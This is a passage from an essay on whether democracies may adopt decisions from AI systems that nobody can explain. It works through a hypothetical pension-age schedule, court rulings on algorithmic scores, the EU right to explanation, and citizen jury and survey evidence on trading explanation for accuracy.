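People also care about the means themselves. *Futarchy* mentions only welfare, but the longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, allows the official measure to count actions as good or bad in themselves. Parliament could therefore deduct points for every unequal treatment of similar workers. But it would have to think of each objectionable method in advance, and a capable system may find methods that nobody has imagined. Parliament might prohibit lower pensions for women but not think to prohibit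 later retirement for people who rarely appeal.

The wording of the choice matters too. Ivanković discusses the political theorist Jamie Kelly's work on framing effects, where equivalent descriptions of a problem lead people to different decisions. When the ministry asks voters about a reform that would reduce old-age poverty from 12% to 9%, it could say that the reform cuts poverty by a quarter or that it leaves nine in every hundred pensioners poor. If voters' answers depend on which description they read, whoever writes the question has helped to choose the aims.

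The obvious remedy is to let citizens revise the aims after seeing the results. They can do this even if they can't understand the system's reasoning, because the schedule it produces is easy to read. Parliament could look at the first version, add a rule that drivers of all vehicles must retire at the same age, and ask for another. It would learn how much the rule would increase poverty and could then decide whether to keep it. This gives up the strict division of labour, because citizens would be judging the means as well as the aims, but it gives them far more control than a single vote on poverty. It works only for features that people can see in the schedule, and it requires the ministry to publish several versions before it adopts one.

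### The comparison with central banks

Democracies already hand important decisions to bodies that most citizens don't understand. Few people could explain why their central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for such delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). The table applies his main conditions to inflation and to the pension schedule.

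| Condition for delegating | Controlling inflation | Setting 40 retirement ages |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can state a goal and monitor it | Yes, for example 2% inflation | Yes for poverty, but not for fairness |
| Society has settled what it wants | Largely | Only that there should be less poverty |
| Politicians would struggle to keep to the goal themselves | Yes, because they may want low interest rates before an election | Partly, because they may favour occupations with strong unions |
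| People can expect the agency's tools to work | Mostly | Unclear, because the policy is new |
| The agency does not make major choices about values or who gets what | Disputed, because interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | No, because the schedule consists of such choices |

The last row is the most damaging to the referendum. Tucker wants elected politicians to make the big decisions about distribution, but a vote to bring poverty below 10% leaves nearly all of those decisions to the system. A narrower delegation would do better. Parliament could set the gaps between occupations' retirement ages and let the system move all 40 ages up or down together as life expectancy changes.

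Central banks also give reasons. Many publish forecasts and accounts of their meetings, their governors answer legislators' questions, and outside economists can say exactly where they think the bank went wrong. An ordinary citizen may follow none of this, but she can follow a journalist who has followed an economist, as Christiano's chain requires. When decisions are delegated to a central bank, the bank gives the reasons for them, but delegation to the pension system would leave nobody to give them. Citizens' acceptance of central banks is therefore weak evidence that authorisation can replace reasons.

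### Whether citizens can consent to advice of unknown content

Voters in the referendum know they are authorising a system they can't understand, but they don't know what it will decide. This alone does not make their choice uninformed. A patient can consent to an operation once she knows its risks and the alternatives. The ministry could likewise publish the system's error rate, a range of schedules it might produce and the number of people who would lose under each. Without something like this, voters would be agreeing to whatever the system decides without knowing the likely results.

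But the patient risks her own body, while the voters also risk the tram drivers' retirement. Lazar makes a similar point about people who accept an online company's terms. The data they share may let the company draw conclusions about others who never agreed, and nobody can consent on their behalf. Consent also requires a reasonable alternative, which the tram drivers don't have. If votes were just a form of consent, no majority could bind a minority. Authorisation has to be something more collective, and its defenders need to explain why those who lose the vote should respect it.

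A majority's decision is usually legitimate partly because the majority has given reasons and might have to change its mind. Beckman and his co-authors note that as early as the 14th century people had begun to argue that public decisions needed reasons beyond a ruler's will. The same applies to a majority of 60%. If it votes to let a system set retirement ages, it can give reasons for using the system, such as its low error rate. But it cannot give tram drivers a reason for the retirement age the system sets for them, and the drivers may reasonably doubt that the voters would have accepted the same uncertainty about their own pensions.

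Yet some authorised decisions stand without reasons. English and American juries normally convict or acquit without explaining themselves, and few people think this makes criminal trials illegitimate. Other safeguards compensate for the missing explanation. The public can hear the evidence, the judge explains the law, both sides present their case, and an appeal court can overturn a conviction if the trial was unfair. The ministry could imitate much of this by publishing the system's evidence, letting the unions submit arguments to the system, and having a human panel check whether the procedure was followed. But it would have no equivalent of the jurors, who are the defendant's fellow citizens and could one day stand trial themselves.

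### Advice from outside the community

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that this difference is fundamental. Citizens accept a judge's decision partly because the judge belongs to the community whose values she interprets, and the community can argue with her or change the law. Abiri quotes another legal scholar, Robert Post, who claims that AI "cannot be a member of any human community". Post compares AI decisions to those of a jury that takes an opinion poll instead of deciding whether someone acted reasonably.

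Abiri gives the example of Delphi, a program trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from people in the United States. It answered that killing a tyrant was wrong, but that it was okay when the question spelled "Tyrant" with a capital letter. This is weak evidence about current systems, which are far more capable and can discuss tyrannicide at length. But the claim about membership doesn't depend on such errors, because even a system that argued brilliantly about pensions would never grow old under the schedule or have to face its neighbours after voting for it.

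It is less clear how much this matters when people make the final decision. Governments also take advice from foreign consultants, who are not members of the community, and few people think this alone makes the resulting laws illegitimate. The minister who adopts the advice is a member, and she can answer for it if she has her own reasons. Abiri's point is strongest where the system decides, or where the minister can only repeat that the system recommends these ages.

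Abiri's remedy is to involve the community in the system's design. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written "constitution", a method called Constitutional AI. The original version listed principles, and "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026) also explains the reasons for them. Abiri objects that a private company has no right to choose such principles for a whole society. He proposes that citizens draft a public constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that developers be required to train the most advanced models in the country on it. Abiri admits that written principles make a system's general values easier to debate but do little to explain particular decisions.

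The newer *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) accepts that limit. Abiri asks lawmakers to set the rules for AI in institutions that people already recognise, publish them in familiar language, and let anyone affected have a decision reconsidered. Where officials cannot explain single decisions, Abiri would accept stable published principles and short letters of reasons instead.

But Abiri is discussing only perceived legitimacy here. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China viewed even online censorship as more legitimate when it followed legal forms, without guaranteeing rights or independent courts. Recognisable procedures can evidently win acceptance for policies that do not deserve it.

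A public constitution could do more than win acceptance if its principles were specific enough to test. Suppose citizens wrote that occupations with similar injury rates must have similar retirement ages. This principle would not explain why the system chose a particular age, but a union could hold the ministry to it, just as it could hold the minister to her own stated reason. A principle such as "treat all workers with respect" would be too vague for the union to test.

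## What courts and laws demand in place of full understanding

If a tram driver took the pensions ministry to court over its retirement schedule, the judges would apply narrower tests than Rawls's, such as whether she could check the facts about herself or contest the result. Courts have already applied such tests to several decision systems that people complained they could not examine. None of these systems was incomprehensible (most were commercial secrets and one was simple arithmetic), but judges would probably start from the same tests for one that was.

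### A secret score in sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) arose from a drive-by shooting in which prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales (pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending). The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the scores, and sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

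Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could challenge them without knowing how they were calculated. He could check the COMPAS report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, such as whether the police had arrested him 12 times, and he could bring other evidence that the scores were wrong.

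The justices did not know how COMPAS worked either. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused, over her objection, to let Northpointe submit a brief.

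The court restricted what judges may do with the scores instead of requiring an explanation of them. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. They must state other factors that independently support the sentence. They must also receive written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised doubts about how the scores treat minorities.

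In effect, a judge must be able to defend the sentence without mentioning COMPAS. The pension officials could defend 31 of the retirement ages this way, but not the other nine. However, the Supreme Court applied its rule leniently. The trial judge had named the scores among the reasons for refusing probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been the same without them, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But people who have seen a score can hardly be sure what they would have decided without it.

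The rule also leaves the score little influence. If the other factors are enough to support the sentence, the score matters only when they would support either of two sentences and the judge uses the score to choose between them. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, and that relying on it would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

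### Scores that teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by scores that measured how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated these scores with a program called EVAAS, and Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how the program worked. For some of those years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it had rated ineffective.

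In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their union sued in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. A public employer that wants to dismiss a teacher must tell her why in enough detail for her to show any error. The court found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to show errors in their scores. Their own expert had failed to reproduce the scores, even with more access to the code than any teacher had, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's data could also change every other teacher's score, so a teacher could be sure of her own score only by checking the data behind all of them.

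The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers knew how the laboratory generally worked and had been able to question its director. That was not enough, because the laboratory no longer had their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested.

The court considered a score accurate as long as SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. It was far more lenient about whether the method measured good teaching. The district needed only a rational basis for using the scores, and the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The court also rejected the teachers' complaint that nobody had told them how to get a better score.

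The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If officials cannot reconcile a secret method with due process, they have to stop using it for dismissals, and the company can keep its secret. The same reply applies to a ministry that says it cannot explain its system.

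The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the district settled. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

Houston argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one of several factors. The Texas court did not believe this, because the district had made low scores a ground for ending teachers' contracts. The two cases therefore came out differently more because of how much the scores affected the decisions than because of how secret the programs were.

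### A rule simple enough to expose

A non-expert could understand how Australia's Robodebt scheme worked. According to *The Right to Explanation*, the system spread a person's annual income evenly across every fortnight of the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have been earning while on benefits and would receive a demand to repay them.

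Anyone who has had seasonal work can see what is wrong with averaging income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their own debts without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their cases. Lawyers could also compare the method with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

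Suppose instead that an incomprehensible system had used two thousand facts about each person to predict who owed money, and had made the same mistakes. The fruit picker could still have defended herself with payslips showing what she had earned and when, and thousands of others could have done the same, one at a time. But nobody could have shown that a single unlawful assumption lay behind all their debts. If statisticians had noticed that the false debts fell mostly on people with irregular work, the government could have answered that every system makes some mistakes and that it cancelled debts whenever people disproved them. It could not give that answer for Robodebt, because the rule was wrong regardless of the facts of any one case.

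A tram driver would be in a weaker position than the fruit picker, because she could not produce a payslip or any other document showing what her retirement age should have been.

### The European right to an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a phone company refused an Austrian customer a mobile contract worth €10 a month. The company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

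EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the EU Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people generally have a moral right to one. The company had to explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, however complex the calculation was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

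The company also could not use trade secrets as a general excuse for withholding an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe did not have to show anyone outside the company how COMPAS worked.

The Court reasoned that people cannot fully use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. This goes further than the American rulings. Loomis could check what went into his score, and Houston's teachers needed to check that SAS had calculated theirs correctly, but neither court said that people must be able to follow the reasoning that leads from the inputs to the score.

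This right applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, covers many of those cases. It applies when somebody bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

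The EU planned for Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. The new date for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services is 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect while no system counted as high-risk. The final law postpones the same rules, so people will probably be unable to use the right before 2 December 2027.

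### Acting for oneself within institutions

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who wrote *The Right to Explanation*, provides the best rationale for rules of this kind. She begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules that he does not know, he cannot answer the charge, and he has no say in what the rules are. He lacks the three abilities that make up what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy:

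- Agency: planning one's conduct around the rules.
- Accountability: getting mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.
- Representation: influencing what the rules are.

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right restricts what decision-makers may do, so it has to protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks self-advocacy is important enough to warrant this protection in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

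To challenge a decision or influence a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally produces the result that the rule rewards. They do not usually need to know what motivated the decision-maker in their own case.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection, that evidence of unfairness would serve people just as well as an explanation and cost less. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the regulator. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family, and a score alone would not tell them that anything was wrong. If they knew why an employer considered the score relevant, they could dispute that reason.

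Few people have time to study every institution that affects them. Vredenburgh would therefore give them free help from experts and advocates, as some welfare systems already do. When Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

This rationale fits the court cases better than public reason does. It explains why a teacher facing dismissal must be able to find errors, and why the Court of Justice tied explanations to the right to contest a decision. It also requires less than public reason does. Vredenburgh notes that a public justification must give reasons sufficient for all citizens, while her explanations need only state the rule and say something about why it is appropriate. A roofer could use such an explanation to win his appeal and still think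 the rule unjust.

Her argument is weaker on cost because she relies partly on using a simpler model's rules to explain a complex one. This may work for systems that are merely opaque, but the pension system's one-page summary gives the wrong ages.

Vredenburgh accepts that it may not be possible to explain some systems accurately, and her answer depends on what they distribute. If the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule it out unless people can learn how to conform to its rules. If it distributes benefits, such as places people compete for, a rough account may be enough, provided it leaves everyone equally well placed. A state pension is surely an entitlement, so she would apparently prohibit an incomprehensible system from deciding who gets one. In Stanford HAI's interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she said that someone with a right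 can object to a system even if it is better overall. But if the only explainable system left 100,000 more pensioners poor, those pensioners might reasonably reject the right, and the burden would then be too great by her own test.

### Whether an incomprehensible system could comply

Suppose again that the pension system rejects a roofer's application for early retirement, although he has bad knees. The table shows what each legal rule would require if it applied to his case.

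| Rule | What the ministry must provide | Could an incomprehensible system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The facts used, warnings about the system, and independent reasons for the decision | Yes, as an adviser |
| Houston | A way to check that the system calculated the result correctly | Yes, if outsiders can rerun it |
| *Dun & Bradstreet* | A short, clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Probably not |
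| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only if an official has her own reasons |

The Houston rule is easy to meet. If the ministry gave the roofer's union the model and the data, an engineer could run it again and get the same refusal. That would reveal whether a clerk had entered somebody else's X-ray, but not whether the model had learned something false about knees, as the hospital model did about asthma. A published system that nobody understands would therefore meet the rule, but a short secret formula would not.

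*Dun & Bradstreet* is much harder to satisfy. A clear summary would not tell the roofer which principles the system actually applied, and the Court has said that describing every step of the computation is not enough. The ministry could comply only by relying on the Court's remark about different data. It could rerun the system and might then truthfully tell him that it would have approved his application if he had worked on roofs for one more year.

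Pamuk has already objected that such statements do not show whether the difference is fair. With an incomprehensible system, they may also fail to show the principle behind the decision. With an ordinary credit score, more income generally helps, so one example gives a customer a reasonable idea of the principle. But the pension system might approve the roofer after one more year and refuse him after two, so one example would not show him the principle. The Court said that national judges could find such a statement sufficient for profiling like that in the Austrian case, and it still required an account of procedure and principles. The stricter reading therefore seems more likely, and under that reading the ministry could not let the system decide alone.

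It could have an official decide instead. If she examined the roofer's scans and concluded that he could still climb a ladder, she could give him the main elements of her decision, as Article 86 requires. If she only signed the refusal, she could describe the system's role accurately but could not explain why he was refused. European judges could still weaken the article by ruling that a list of the data used counts as the "main elements".

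These rules mostly protect people from decisions about them as individuals, so they would do little against a general law like the schedule. A court that applied the Texas court's rational-basis test would probably uphold the schedule, because a minister could rationally believe that it would reduce poverty. Before American agencies adopt a general rule, however, they must publish the need for it, their authority to make it and their reasons, and invite comments. A ministry under the same duty could give its reasons for the schedule as a whole, but the tram drivers would have to comment on their two extra years without knowing the reason for them.

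## What citizens say when asked to trade explanation for accuracy

Public reason concerns what citizens could reasonably accept, so it helps to know what they actually accept once they have had the choice explained to them. Researchers in several European countries and the United States have asked people whether they would give up explanations for more accurate decisions, and how they feel about governments using AI.

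The answers measure only perceived legitimacy, so they cannot settle whether the ministry may impose the pension schedule. Citizens might approve of it because the minister misled them, or reject it because they disliked her. But the answers can still challenge the theory that no reasonable person could accept an unexplained decision. Its defenders have to explain what is unreasonable about people who accept one after days of discussion, for reasons that others can follow.

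### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match a national survey of how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions. They excluded anyone with expertise or a special interest in the subject, and paid each juror £500 plus expenses. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. Their deliberation was probably close to the "respectable amount" of good reasoning that Gaus expects of citizens.

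The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging whether an offender was likely to reoffend. For each use they chose among three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as human experts, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than human experts and gave almost no explanation.

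| Jurors (of 36) who | Stroke | Kidney | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chose A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| chose B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| chose C (most accurate) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| called an explanation very or fairly important to the individual | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors thought an explanation was important, but only three jurors in total chose a system that would provide one. In the criminal justice case, 28 jurors gave up some accuracy to get at least a partial explanation. The preference for system B in hiring came almost entirely from Coventry, where 14 of the 18 jurors chose it. The Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems.

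On strokes, jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis saves lives and that doctors do not usually explain how they reached one. On kidneys, one juror compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that he has won but not the order in which the balls came up. The comparison leaves out the patients who did not get the kidney. Choosing who receives a scarce organ can greatly disadvantage some people for the benefit of others, as the pension schedule does, yet nearly all the jurors were willing to leave the choice unexplained. That is some evidence against the view that people who lose out are always owed a reason. But the jurors seem to have thought mainly about how a better match wastes fewer kidneys, which helps everyone on the waiting list. One juror did object that the data would favour patients who were already fairly healthy.

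Jurors saw less to gain from accuracy in hiring, since a job may have no single best candidate and a better shortlist mainly helps the recruitment company. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, some jurors doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. They also thought an explanation would give the police something to discuss with the offender, and might help him change. Jurors who favoured system C replied that it would reduce the risk to the public and remove the biases of individual officers.

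The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between medicine and the other fields. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from people subject to the systems' decisions. An applicant with 40 unexplained rejections might have changed some votes. The organisers also set the accuracy levels themselves to make the choices clear, so jurors did not have to decide, as the pensions minister does, whether system C was really as good as its makers said.

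Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields rather than grant a general right to an explanation. They also mention a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

The juries did not consider a general law like the pension schedule. Some of their reasons for wanting explanations would apply to it better than others. A tram driver cannot use an explanation to become a stronger candidate for early retirement, but she has the same reason as the jurors to worry that biased records affected the result.

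### What surveys add

Surveys reach many more people than juries, though respondents may spend only a few minutes on the subject. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the UK read short accounts of how the government handles tax, welfare and bail. Some accounts described officials doing the work, while others described AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. People who read about the benefits of AI trusted the government half a point more. They also felt more strongly that they were losing control over what government does (4.50 compared with 4.14 on a seven-point scale).

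Other respondents read about the same benefits and one of three drawbacks: the AI's decisions were opaque, the government could become too dependent on it, or people might be unable to challenge its decisions. Whichever drawback they read about, they trusted the government less than people who had read about human officials, and their sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of them wanted the state to use less AI.

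The passage on opacity also raised concerns about data privacy, which may have caused some of its effect. No version mentioned that human officials can also be hard to understand or challenge. Still, the jurors accepted an opaque system in medicine, while these respondents reacted strongly against opacity. One likely reason is that the respondents could ask for less AI without giving anything up, whereas a juror who wanted explanations for stroke patients had to accept more wrong diagnoses.

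People seem to mind AI less when it only advises. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, surveyed 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind farms. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision. Respondents thought citizens had slightly less influence when AI made the proposals (0.23 points less on a five-point scale). The researchers detected no difference in how fair the process seemed, whether people expected it to achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. This is a fairly good result for AI, because few planning decisions involve a citizens' council.

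The study built on an experiment that two of its authors had run in 2019 with 572 members of a German online panel. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the European Union's budget but read different accounts of who had divided up the money. Those who were told that AI alone had decided rated citizens' influence 0.49 points lower on a five-point scale than those who were told that politicians had. They also rated the fairness of the process and their acceptance of the decision about 0.35 points lower each. When participants were told that politicians had chosen among the AI's suggestions, only the rating for influence was clearly lower, by 0.26 points. Since the budget was the same, these differences evidently reflected people's views of who had made it. The panel members were unpaid volunteers, most with higher education, so the figures may not hold for Germans in general.

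Very little human involvement may be enough to reassure citizens. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and had the final say. The exception was Black liberals, among whom the difference only shrank. The minister could perhaps win much of the acceptance available to her by briefly reviewing the schedule before she signs it. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

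### How much difference reasons make

Reasons also make automated decisions seem fairer, even when the reasons contain almost no information. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare application and a university application. Some letters had an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

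| Reason | Example from the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The office applies the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | Considering centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause of the result | The chosen centres have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

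Without reasons, automated decisions scored 0.58 points below human ones. Reasons about the applicant's own case reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. In the university letters signed by an official, an empty reason did better than a statement of the admission criteria, and about as well as reasons about the applicant herself. Similarly, people in a photocopier experiment let a stranger jump the queue when her only reason was that she had to make copies.

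Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes an experiment that tested a mock version of a Dutch police system on 717 people. Any explanation increased their trust and made them more likely to follow the system's advice. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed people in France, Germany and Italy and found that a non-technical explanation made them only modestly more willing to let a system decide. It did so mainly by improving their attitudes to the system, and less by changing their beliefs about it.

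People may also accept a decision more readily when they learn how the issue affects others. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences of policy issues and displayed them beside predictions of how much support each policy had. In an experiment with 181 people, using this display increased the perceived legitimacy of decisions, although every participant saw some decisions that went against their preferences. Tram drivers might similarly resent the schedule less after hearing roofers describe their knee problems. They would learn something true about the people the reform is meant to help, but not why the burden should fall on tram drivers in particular.

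### Acceptance won by the wrong reasons

Some theorists of transparency conclude that a government seeking acceptance should publish justifications for its decisions rather than open up the whole process. If it released records of every meeting, all the code and the training data, few people could find what mattered. Officials working in full view might be afraid to ask basic questions or change their minds. Citizens might trust the government less once they saw how messy its decisions were, or suspect that the published code was not the code in use. Citizens can learn from a short justification what the government decided, why, and who is responsible, so they can object if something looks wrong.

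The claim that justifications work better than full disclosure is still largely a conjecture. The German letters support part of it, because one sentence about an applicant's case made a large difference, but Henning and Langenbach did not compare such sentences with full disclosure.

Officials may offer whatever reasons look best. Defenders of the approach reply that officials who expect to justify a decision will weigh it more carefully beforehand, and that even lobbyists in Brussels have to offer serious arguments behind closed doors. This is plausible when the people who give the reasons also make the decision. But the pension system produces its schedule before anyone looks for reasons, so the minister's need to justify the schedule afterwards does not affect the ages in it.

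The experiments suggest that the public would not notice if the reasons it was given were false. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons in the letters rather than taking them from a real system, and used the same ones for human and automated decisions. Readers could not check these reasons, so they would have given the same ratings if the reasons had been false. A ministry could exploit this by drafting 20 explanations of the tram drivers' retirement age, testing each on 500 people and publishing the one rated fairest. Approval would rise and fewer people would ask questions, so the public might never find out if the real reason was a bad one.

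None of these researchers tested advice that even experts cannot understand. The juries came closest with system C, which gave almost no explanation of its diagnoses. But doctors know what a stroke is and can often establish later whether a patient had one, whereas no pensions expert can establish later whether tram drivers should have retired two years after bus drivers. The survey respondents who read about opaque AI may also have assumed that an engineer understood it.

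A closer test would show people the pension schedule and the system's record, and tell them truthfully that no economist, engineer or official knows why tram drivers must work longer. A second group would see only the schedule, the record and the system's clear one-page summary, and say whether they accepted the schedule. They would then learn that the summary gives the wrong ages, and answer again. If most still accepted the schedule, they were probably relying on the record. If most changed their minds, they had accepted it because of a false explanation.

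## What democratic control loses when decisions lack public reasons

Suppose the minister puts the whole schedule into force, including the nine ages her officials cannot defend. The harm to the tram drivers is the most obvious. But opposition politicians, voters, judges and the officials who will write later schedules also need the reasons behind a law, and they won't have them for those nine ages.

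### The first ten years of the schedule

The lack of public reasons affects the opposition first. If the minister had said that tram drivers must work longer because trams are easier on the back, the opposition's pensions spokesman could have looked up tram drivers' neck injuries or asked about metro drivers. Without a reason to examine, he can only propose that tram and bus drivers retire at the same age. The minister answers that, according to the system, this would leave more pensioners poor. He can't show that she is wrong, because he doesn't know what the two extra years were for. He can still attack the reform's aims, but on the ages themselves he can do little more than ask parliament to distrust the system.

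By the election four years later, poverty has fallen to 11% instead of the promised 9%, and there has been a recession. Suppose a good schedule would have reached its target 70% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and voters thought beforehand that the two were equally likely. Given the missed target, there is a two-in-three chance that the schedule was bad, so voters who throw out the government on this evidence have a one-in-three chance of punishing it for bad luck.

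A stated reason would have given citizens something else to check. If trams are easier on the back, older tram drivers should not be taking much more sick leave than before, even in a recession. Suppose sick leave would stay low 80% of the time under a good schedule and 30% of the time under a bad one. If sick leave has risen, the chance that the schedule was bad rises to seven in eight. If it has stayed low, that chance falls to three in seven, and the government has a fair case for blaming the recession.

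The tram drivers' union has gone to court. In many countries, judges can overturn a ministry's regulation if officials relied on something irrelevant. The stock example in English law is a school that dismisses a teacher for having red hair. When the judge asks what the ministry took into account, it hands over the two million considerations. She can confirm that the ministry followed the right procedure, and statisticians can help her test a suspicion she already has, such as ethnic bias, but she cannot go through all the considerations and strike out the bad ones.

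By the tenth schedule, most of the officials who once designed pension policy have retired. Few young economists have replaced them, because nobody expects to make a career of designing pensions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for this process, in which people stop acquiring skills they expect machines to take over and so make the takeover more likely. Nobody at the ministry can now draft an alternative schedule if parliament asks for one.

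Those who run the system, by contrast, can gain a way to favour a group without defending the choice. Suppose small changes to the system's settings produce slightly different schedules, all with a forecast of about 9%, and one in ten lets dockers retire a year earlier. If the minister's party needs votes in three port towns, her staff can run the system 20 times, which gives them an 88% chance of getting at least one schedule that favours dockers. She can then truthfully tell parliament that the system recommended it. If she had to give a reason, she would have to make a claim about dockers that others could dispute. A public log of every run would expose this trick, but not an engineer who had built the same preference into the system from the start.

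### Checks that fail together

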